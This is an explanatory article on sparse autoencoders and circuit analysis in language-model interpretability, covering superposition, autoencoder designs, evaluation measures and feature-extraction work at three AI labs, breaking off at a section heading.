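# Sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis: how AI labs try to reverse-engineer language models

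## What it means to reverse-engineer a language model

Sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis are two methods for working out what happens inside a language model. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Nobody writes the rules it follows. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's predictions are good, and the method it learns exists only in those weights. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's internal activity into a large set of components, many of which people can name. Circuit analysis traces how such components affect one another to produce an output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the largest models, all ran research programmes on these methods, hoping to one day understand a large model completely.

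Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people understand a network when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve a practical goal such as controlling it. A plausible explanation is not enough, because networks often solve problems in ways nobody would guess. For example, one small transformer learned to do addition modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face, using a method based on Fourier transforms that made sense to researchers only in retrospect.

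### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and each layer reads the current vector and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

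Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between positions. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a model needs the information that "keys" is plural at the last word, and only attention can bring it there. Several attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, takes some of the information in the residual stream there, and adds it to the stream at the current position.

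The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The classic choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second set of weights determines what the neuron adds back to the stream. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 such layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one internal point for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 20 or the outputs of all the neurons in one MLP.

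Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers wrote at that position. Researchers can therefore calculate the direct effect of an early layer on a later one, however many layers lie between, by multiplying the weights with which the early layer writes by the weights with which the later layer reads. It also means that many neurons share the same stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, by layer 25 of a 50-layer model the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its entries by a hundred to one.

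### Why single neurons looked uninterpretable

Single neurons are the obvious place to look for meaning, and in image models this worked surprisingly well. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits project at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It made three claims, which it labelled speculative: that the basic units of neural networks are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents; that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously; and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks.

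Their strongest example was a family of neurons that respond to curves. The team used the weights to work out how earlier layers produce these neurons' responses, then set new weights by hand based on that explanation. The handmade version behaved much like the original. They also found a car detector that combines wheels at the bottom of an image patch with windows at the top.

Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Visualising what activates it produced whiskers, fur and shiny bonnets, with no feature common to all three. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections. Even the car feature, which has its own neuron in one layer, is spread in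 the next layer over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still retrieve the dog feature accurately.

Language models turned out to be harder to reverse-engineer. The 2021 transformer work covered only models with no MLPs and at most two attention layers. It did identify a real mechanism, the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that while a few neurons made sense at once, the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts.

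### Features as directions

The way round this is to stop taking neurons one by one. An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Each neuron is one axis of that space, but a feature could just as well correspond to a direction that runs between the axes, a fixed mixture of many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is that models do store features in this way. The activation for a text is then a sum,

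z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

in which each a is the fixed direction of one feature and each z is how strongly that feature is present. Only this last step has to be linear. The computation by which a model detects sarcasm can be as convoluted as anything.

Some of the evidence that models represent features as directions dates from 2013, when researchers found that the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was near the vector for "queen". Since then, researchers have used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, to read many properties from activations. They have also changed models' behaviour by adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) added an argument based on how networks compute. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature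 in one step if the feature lies along a direction, whereas a more tangled code would require several steps.

Still, the linear representation hypothesis is less definite than its name suggests. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the stronger claim that a linear probe can read each feature back out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ on which representations count as the same. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admitted that this is slightly circular. Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model to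 check an answer against, and much of the later dispute about these methods stems from that.

### Superposition: five features in two dimensions

A sum of directions can hold more features than there are dimensions. This is the superposition hypothesis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates it on a network small enough to draw. The network receives five numbers, the features. Each is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and some count for more than others in the training score. The network has to squeeze the five numbers x into two numbers h and then rebuild them:

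h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. When the features are always present, training gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and leaves out the other three, as classical statistics would. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the model represents four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

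Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31. Suppose only one feature is present, at strength 1. Its reading is 1, but its two neighbours each read 0.31 even though they are absent. The two features on the far side read −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. A negative bias b can reduce the 0.31 readings to zero as well, and slightly longer direction vectors bring the present feature's reading back up to 1. So with one feature present, the network can get all five readings right.

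The scheme can fail badly when two features are present. If they are not neighbours, their vectors add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly at the feature between them. Before any bias is added, the absent feature therefore reads 0.62, while the two present ones read 0.19 each. The scheme still works when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. Two or more coincide on about 8 per cent of inputs if each is absent 90 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent if each is absent half the time. Training balances the benefit of storing another feature against the interference it causes, so the rarer the features are, the more of them are worth storing.

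Few directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another in two dimensions, but the number grows exponentially with the dimension, so a space of thousands of dimensions can hold a great many. Garg and colleagues proved that if there are m features and at most k are ever present together, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read every feature to a fixed accuracy, and that the number can't be much smaller. Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of features only doubles the dimensions needed for a given k. The k² arises because overlaps between the directions of different features add up. With k features present, each overlap has to stay below the tolerated error divided by k, and random directions get that close to perpendicular only if the dimension grows with the square of k.

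In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper measured overlap in the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. This matrix holds tens of thousands of vectors, one per token, in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable. The informative result was that the average squared overlap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as it does when vectors are well spread out. But the measurement covers only tokens, which the designers listed in advance, and not the concepts in a model's middle layers, for which there is no such list. In 2026, some researchers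 also challenged the superposition picture itself.

It is also unclear whether a model has one true set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that it does if a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis holds and inputs combine features richly enough. Any smaller set of directions that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. They conceded that this conclusion might count against the hypothesis, since sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn different sets. Their theory predicts that the most common features should still recur as the autoencoders grow. In sets of about 4,000 learned directions, about 70 per cent had a match in all five larger sets, which ranged up to 131,072 directions. This is decent support, but it leaves about 30 per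 cent unmatched and comes from two embedding models, which turn text into vectors rather than generate text.

### Parts first, then circuits

If superposition is real, the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis, and researchers must first find the right one. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes three options: train models without superposition, which would probably perform much worse; find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training; or combine the two. The labs mostly chose the second. Elhage and colleagues expected it to be hard because nobody knows how many directions to look for, and because a large model would require factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens. The sparse autoencoder became the standard tool for this. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a very large set.

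The second job is to trace how the parts interact. Once researchers have found meaningful units, they can study which ones affect which others and follow the chain from the prompt to the answer. Sharkey and colleagues add a further step, which is to test whether the resulting account is correct and return to the decomposition if it fails.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) argues that the easier alternative to reverse-engineering, naming a concept and searching for it directly, is misleading. For example, an image model has a layer that detects dog heads, and the layer just before it detects snouts, fur and eyes. Those features together predict a dog head very well, so a researcher who uses a linear probe to look for a dog detector in the earlier layer will find evidence of one, even though the network doesn't build it until the next layer.

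The research programme moved from images to language as its researchers changed labs. Olah had worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders made it a central part of the new company. Anthropic published the mathematical framework in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* in December 2021 and the toy models in September 2022. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) presented the first large set of interpretable components from a language model. That model had a single layer. By May 2024 Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and in March 2025 it published circuits from Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also built large sparse autoencoders.

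### What complete understanding was for

Much of the motive was safety. Olah wanted to be able to support claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually measures average performance on familiar inputs, but a claim like this must hold even in the worst case, including on inputs nobody has tried. A complete list of features would cover every unit of the model's computation, so people could check them one by one. If none could be used for deliberate deception, that would be evidence that the model doesn't deliberately deceive, which no amount of sampling its answers can provide. Elhage and colleagues hoped the same list would also reveal "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody had thought to test for.

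The argument depends heavily on having a complete list of features, because a list that is missing a tenth of them guarantees nothing about behaviour that depends on that tenth. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative and said there was a significant chance it wouldn't work. Amodei later described a more modest goal, a sort of brain scan with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems. Such a scan can be useful even if it misses some. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years.

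Evidence on how far this work has progressed comes from three kinds of study. In extraction runs, labs train sparse autoencoders on increasingly large models and count how many components they extract and how many of those people can label. These counts don't establish that the labels are right or that the model uses the components. Controlled tests get closer to establishing this because the researchers know the answer beforehand, for instance because they planted the features themselves. Comparisons with simpler methods, such as linear probes, measure usefulness. A method could do worse in one comparison and still describe the model accurately, though repeated poor results would make that harder to believe.

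Circuit case studies examine a model in the most detail. Researchers follow a single prompt from input to answer, then interfere with the steps and see whether the answer changes. This can establish that a mechanism operates on that prompt, but how typical the prompt is remains unknown. Measures of coverage and resource use bear most directly on completeness, since they quantify what the components fail to reconstruct and what it would take to find the rest. Safety investigations are the most practical test, because they check whether a team with these tools finds a flaw it would otherwise have missed. A team can do so with a very partial picture of the model, so a success is evidence that the tools are useful but hardly any evidence that researchers could read a whole model.

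## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

### From activations to latents

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers choose one point inside a trained language model, such as the residual stream after layer 20. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation there for every token, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used 8 billion tokens for each autoencoder. Raw activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers. To make the same training settings work at every layer, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) rescaled each layer's activations by a fixed number when training *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models.

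The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x of n numbers into a much longer list f of M numbers, one for each latent:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

The encoder first subtracts c, a list of n numbers that serves as a typical activation. Each row of the matrix E holds the weights of one latent, and b adds a separate constant, or bias, for each latent. As in a neuron, the ReLU sets negative results to zero. A latent is active on a token if its entry in f is above zero.

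The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore c plus a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its latent. Under the linear representation hypothesis, activations have this same form.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

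loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. The penalty is needed because M is much larger than n, so there are infinitely many ways to rebuild an activation exactly, and most of them use many latents at once. The loss doesn't include any measure of concepts or meanings, which people look for afterwards.

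Training can lower this loss without making the latents sparser, because halving every latent's strength and doubling the length of every column of D leaves x̂ unchanged but halves the penalty. The usual fix is to rescale each column to length 1 after every training step. Another is to multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two numbers, c is zero, and the dictionary holds three latents. Latent A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. There are two simple ways to rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly:

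3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty differs. With λ = 1, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 for using A and B and 5 for using C alone, so training favours C.

That is the right answer if the model has a feature in C's direction, but not if it has two separate features, A and B, that are both present. If A stands for "red" and B for "triangle", a single latent for "red triangle" gives a lower loss than two whenever they occur together, even if the model handles colour and shape independently. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe this as feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The loss can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only how briefly the dictionary describes the activation.

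The penalty also distorts the strength of C. If C has strength a, the squared error is (5 − a)² and the whole loss is (5 − a)² + a. At the true strength, a = 5, the loss is 5. Setting the derivative, −2(5 − a) + 1, to zero gives a = 4.5, where the loss is lower, at 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. This bias, known as shrinkage, is λ/2 (here 0.5) whatever the feature's strength, so a feature weaker than 0.5 is set to zero.

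The encoder also has to find good strengths in a single step, which is difficult. Suppose its rows are the same as the three directions and it has no bias. On (3, 4), the latents are 3, 4 and 5, and together they rebuild (6, 8), twice the true activation. A bias of −4 on each latent would set A and B to 0, but it would also cut C from 5 to 1. Training can partly fix this by giving a latent an encoder row that differs from its direction. With the row (1, −0.75), for example, A is 0 on (3, 4) and still 5 on (5, 0). No row can similarly keep C's latent at zero on both A and B while leaving it active on C, because C's direction is a positive mixture of the other two. Any row that gives zero or less on both A and B also gives zero or less on C.

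### Separating detection from measurement

Most later designs start from the fact that the encoder must both decide which latents are active and estimate how strong they are. The L1 penalty helps it choose the active latents but makes its estimates of their strength worse. Penalising L0, the number of active latents, would avoid this because the count doesn't depend on their strength. But gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly. A slight change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust them.

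*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder in two. One part, the gate, decides which latents are active, and the other estimates their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. The gate's on-off decision provides no gradient, so the loss includes an extra term that trains the gate's raw values to reconstruct the activation too. The two parts share the directions of their encoder rows, so the split adds only two parameters per latent. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstructions.

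TopK drops the L1 penalty. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues kept the k largest latents on each token, set the rest to zero, and trained on squared error alone. In the worked example, with encoder rows equal to the directions and k = 1, the readings 3, 4 and 5 become 0, 0 and 5, and the reconstruction is exact. Researchers can also choose L0 directly instead of guessing which λ will produce it. To test how much shrinkage had hurt reconstruction in autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, Gao and colleagues kept the chosen latents fixed and re-optimised only their strengths. The strengths rose on average, as expected, but this closed only part of the gap to TopK, so the penalty must also have led to worse latents or worse choices among them.

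TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of latents. With k = 2 and the same simple encoder, the example would keep both C and B and rebuild (3, 8). In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of 4,096 tokens and k = 32, they keep the 131,072 largest values, regardless of which tokens they belong to. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. The token that marks the beginning of a text, which carries little information, used very few. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's latents don't depend on which other texts are in the batch.

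JumpReLU, from Google DeepMind, learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. Readings below the threshold become zero, and readings above it pass through unchanged. In the worked example, thresholds of 4.5 would set A and B to zero and leave C at 5. The loss penalises L0 directly. To get round the missing gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the average loss over many tokens, which changes smoothly with the threshold even though the loss on one token jumps. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off on the few tokens where its reading was just above it, which lowers the penalty by λ on each of those tokens but changes the reconstruction error. The training procedure estimates the net effect on the loss from readings in a narrow window around the threshold and moves the threshold accordingly.

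Moving away from plain ReLU with an L1 penalty brought a large gain, but the choice among the newer designs matters much less. A Gated SAE with shared rows is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE, and BatchTopK becomes one with a single common threshold once training ends. Their results are also close. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations as well as TopK or slightly better, and its designers considered it a mild improvement. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but on Gemma, substituting JumpReLU's reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions at two of the three sparsity levels they tried.

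A larger dictionary can lower L0 through feature splitting, in which separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation, leaving no latent that represents punctuation in general. In feature absorption, a related problem, the general latent remains but stops firing on cases that a narrower latent covers. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, address both problems by training parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own. The loss adds up several reconstruction errors, for instance one using only the first 1,000 latents, one using the first 10,000 and one using all 100,000. Because the first 1,000 must reconstruct every activation without the rest, a latent for punctuation in general is more useful there than one for commas. Later latents can then add the details. Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption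 and composition on Gemma 2 2B, but slightly higher reconstruction error.

### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. With a ReLU, a latent whose reading is below zero on every token has zero output and zero gradient, so training cannot bring it back. The L1 penalty makes this more likely because it pushes every strength towards zero. A TopK latent dies in a similar way if it is never among the k largest. Dead latents waste computation and leave fewer latents to describe the activation. In Gao and colleagues' runs without any remedy, up to 90 per cent of latents died, which they defined as not activating for 10 million tokens.

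An early remedy was to give dead latents new weights at intervals. Gao and colleagues instead initialised each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction and added a second term to the loss. This term uses the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct whatever the active latents missed, and adds the squared error of that reconstruction to the loss with a weight of about 1/32. It gives dead latents a gradient again and trains them on the part of the activation that the dictionary captures worst, while adding about 10 per cent to the computation. Together, the two changes reduced the share of dead latents to 7 per cent in OpenAI's largest autoencoder.

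They aren't always enough. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data, still found dead latents in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs when only about 15 latents were active per token. Many of these latents did activate occasionally, but too rarely to show up during the test period, so a count of dead latents depends partly on how long researchers wait. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute much of the problem to dictionaries whose directions overlap heavily. On artificial data with strongly overlapping directions, TopK lost over 95 per cent of its latents. Their own method, which adjusts the penalty for each latent and adds a second penalty on squared strength, lost about 41 per cent. However, they gave TopK none of the usual remedies, so the comparison exaggerates their method's advantage over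 normal practice.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a simpler approach. If an activation consists of one latent's direction at strength 5, the encoder should output 5, which requires the dot product of the latent's encoder row and decoder direction to equal 1. Standard training doesn't constrain this product, and many latents end up with values near zero. These tend to be the latents people can't interpret. *Aligned Training* builds the constraint into the encoder, with no extra loss term. In dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, this left almost none dead, compared with roughly 20 per cent under ordinary ReLU training. Runs from different random starting points also produced more similar dictionaries. So far, the method has been tested only on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, which are small models.

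### Latents that are active too often

The opposite problem is a latent that is active on a large share of all tokens. Such latents are often hard to interpret. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU dictionaries of 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06 per cent, or at most about 80, were active on more than a tenth of tokens. Yet 80 such latents would account for at least eight of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token.

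In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced the problem to the L0 penalty. A latent's frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active, and the average L0 across many tokens is the sum of these frequencies. Two latents with frequencies of 10 per cent each therefore receive the same penalty as one at 19 per cent and one at 1 per cent. Because the penalty controls the average frequency but not the spread, a very frequent latent will form whenever it helps the reconstruction.

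Their fix adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. The penalty for a latent with frequency p is then about p + p²/p₀ instead of p, where p₀ is a scale that researchers choose. If p₀ is 10 per cent, the penalty rises by a tenth for a latent active on 1 per cent of tokens and becomes six times as large for one active on half of all tokens. This change removed most of the very frequent latents and left the rest of the distribution much as it was, but it made reconstructions slightly worse.

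It is less clear whether this is an improvement. Smith and colleagues pointed out that some frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has been able to interpret. The new penalty might also improve the statistics just by splitting one obscure latent into several rarer, equally obscure ones.

### Training practice since 2025

Google DeepMind nevertheless adopted the idea. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the models in that December 2025 release use JumpReLU with a frequency penalty and a version of the Matryoshka loss. An aggressive version of the frequency penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. The release also removes JumpReLU's main inconvenience, the need to try many values of λ to reach a given L0. It uses a penalty that depends on the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, so training settles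 near the target.

Squared error treats every part of an activation alike, although some parts may have no effect on the model's output and others a large one. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a short final phase of training for a few autoencoders, in which they inserted the reconstruction into the running model and also penalised changes in the model's next-token probabilities. For Gemma's chat models, they continued training the finished autoencoders on the chat models' own replies. This takes less compute than training new autoencoders, and Smith and colleagues had found little difference between the two approaches in their tests.

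Newer work has mostly modified these designs instead of replacing them. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines how long latents stay active across a text, still uses BatchTopK for every autoencoder. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) randomly replace 30 per cent of tokens in the training text with an ellipsis before it enters the language model, which breaks up words that usually occur together. With 20 active latents per token on Gemma 2 2B, masking raised a score for avoiding absorption from 90.8 to 94.6 out of 100. With 80, it lowered the score from 99.0 to 97.3, so masking seems to help mainly when the limit on active latents is tight.

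### Measuring the reconstruction

Three measures appear in nearly every paper. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, and lower values mean a sparser description. Variance explained compares the autoencoder's squared error with that of a trivial guess, the average activation μ:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − μ‖²)

Variance explained is 100 per cent for a perfect reconstruction and 0 per cent for one that always outputs the average. It usually rises as L0 rises and the code becomes less sparse, so either figure means little without the other. In Narayanaswamy and colleagues' standard Matryoshka runs on Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000 latents, variance explained was 53.5 per cent at an L0 of 20 and 69.9 per cent at an L0 of 160.

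The third measure, loss recovered, tests whether the reconstruction preserves what the model needs. Researchers replace the activation with x̂ while the model runs and measure its prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They compare this with the normal loss and with the loss after setting the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

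This score makes autoencoders look better than they are. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores highly. If the normal loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with x̂ is 2.2, the score is 98 per cent, although the rise from 2 to 2.2 may undo a great deal of training. OpenAI's largest autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent, but with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's training computation. Gao and colleagues consider this comparison of training computation a more natural measure. Many later papers report the increase in loss instead.

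Good scores on all three measures would not show that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues noted that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible activation. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, but reveal no structure.

### Labelling the latents

Researchers usually start interpreting a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. If these are all about tax law, a reasonable first guess is that the latent responds to tax law. But the strongest examples can be misleading, since passages that activate the latent more weakly often look unrelated, so careful studies show examples from the whole range. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU study, five people judged 405 latents this way, five from each of 81 autoencoders, without knowing which design each came from. They found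 Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents about equally interpretable. The sample is large enough to rule out a dramatic difference between designs, but not a small one.

A latent's effect on the output is a second clue. Researchers can multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores to see which tokens the latent directly promotes. They can also remove the latent while the model runs and see which scores change. This includes its effects through later layers. For example, Gao and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 Small that is active inside quotation marks, most strongly inside nested ones, and raises the scores of tokens that close them. Here the input and output support the same label. When they don't, a label based on the input alone is at best incomplete.

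No team can read examples for millions of latents, so language models now write most labels. Researchers typically show a model some passages, along with the latent's strength on each token, and ask for a short explanation. To score the explanation, they give it to a model along with passages where the strengths are hidden, and ask the model to predict them. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash to score 1,000 latents from each autoencoder. They asked for predictions on the same passages the model had used to write the explanation, which is easier than predicting on new text. Even latents from an autoencoder with random weights scored above zero on average, though much lower than those from trained autoencoders, so a modest positive score is weak evidence that a label is right.

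Explanations also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" covers all these cases and scored well, but it also covers many sentences where the latent is inactive, so it has high recall but low precision. Testing precision requires passages that don't activate the latent, and near misses become more important as latents become more specific. The procedure for Gemma Scope 2 gives a model a mix of active and inactive passages and has it pick out the ones that activate the latent.

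Even if the scores for single latents are reliable, their average over a dictionary can be a very misleading measure of how well people can understand the model. Smith and colleagues constructed an extreme case, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical dictionary of 100,000 latents. Of these, 99,000 each respond to one particular pair of words, so they are trivial to label. The other 1,000 are active on nearly every token, do all the reconstruction, and make no sense to anyone. By a plain average, 99 per cent of the latents are interpretable. But on any given token, about 1,000 uninterpretable latents are active alongside perhaps one interpretable one, so a person looking at the model's activity would understand almost none of it.

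They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active, which in this example lowers the average to about 0.1 per cent. For real autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, the plain averages showed no clear pattern across designs. With weighting, nearly all designs became less interpretable as L0 rose, so the extra latents that improved the reconstruction also made it harder to interpret. JumpReLU with the frequency penalty was the exception. Its weighted score rose again beyond a certain L0, and Smith and colleagues could not explain why.

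## Feature extraction at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Between 2023 and 2025, the three labs trained sparse autoencoders on steadily larger models, starting with a one-layer transformer. Anthropic and OpenAI then built a few very large dictionaries for their own commercial models, while Google DeepMind built hundreds of smaller ones for open models and released them for free.

### A model with one layer

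Anthropic's team first tried to train models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues allowed very few neurons to be active at a time, in the extreme case only one, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explained this with a small calculation. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

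In "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion MLP activations from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. They chose autoencoders over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself can't access. An encoder works much like an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly access whatever the encoder can.

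Their most thorough example was a latent for Arabic script, from a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron was nearly as specific to Arabic script, and the one whose activity best matched the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent was active instead.

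An autoencoder learns only from activations, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. To check, Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent while the model ran, and the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. Its dictionary contained a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first one's. They thought such matches suggested that features exist beyond individual models, but took no position on whether models are composed of features or features are only a convenient description. That caution was sensible, because both transformers had learned from the same text, and a script with its own alphabet is about the easiest pattern to find in it.

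### Claude 3 Sonnet

Nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They chose the residual stream halfway through the network because they expected to find abstract features there, and because its vectors have fewer entries than an MLP layer has neurons, which reduces the compute needed for training. They trained three autoencoders of the original kind, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, containing about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

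The computation needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues ran many smaller experiments to find the best balance between the two for a given amount of computation. At the best balance, the training loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of computation reduced it by about the same percentage. As computation increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to set the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent run.

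The trends didn't prevent dead latents. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only a little over four times as many working latents, about 12 million compared with 2.7 million.

### What the latents responded to

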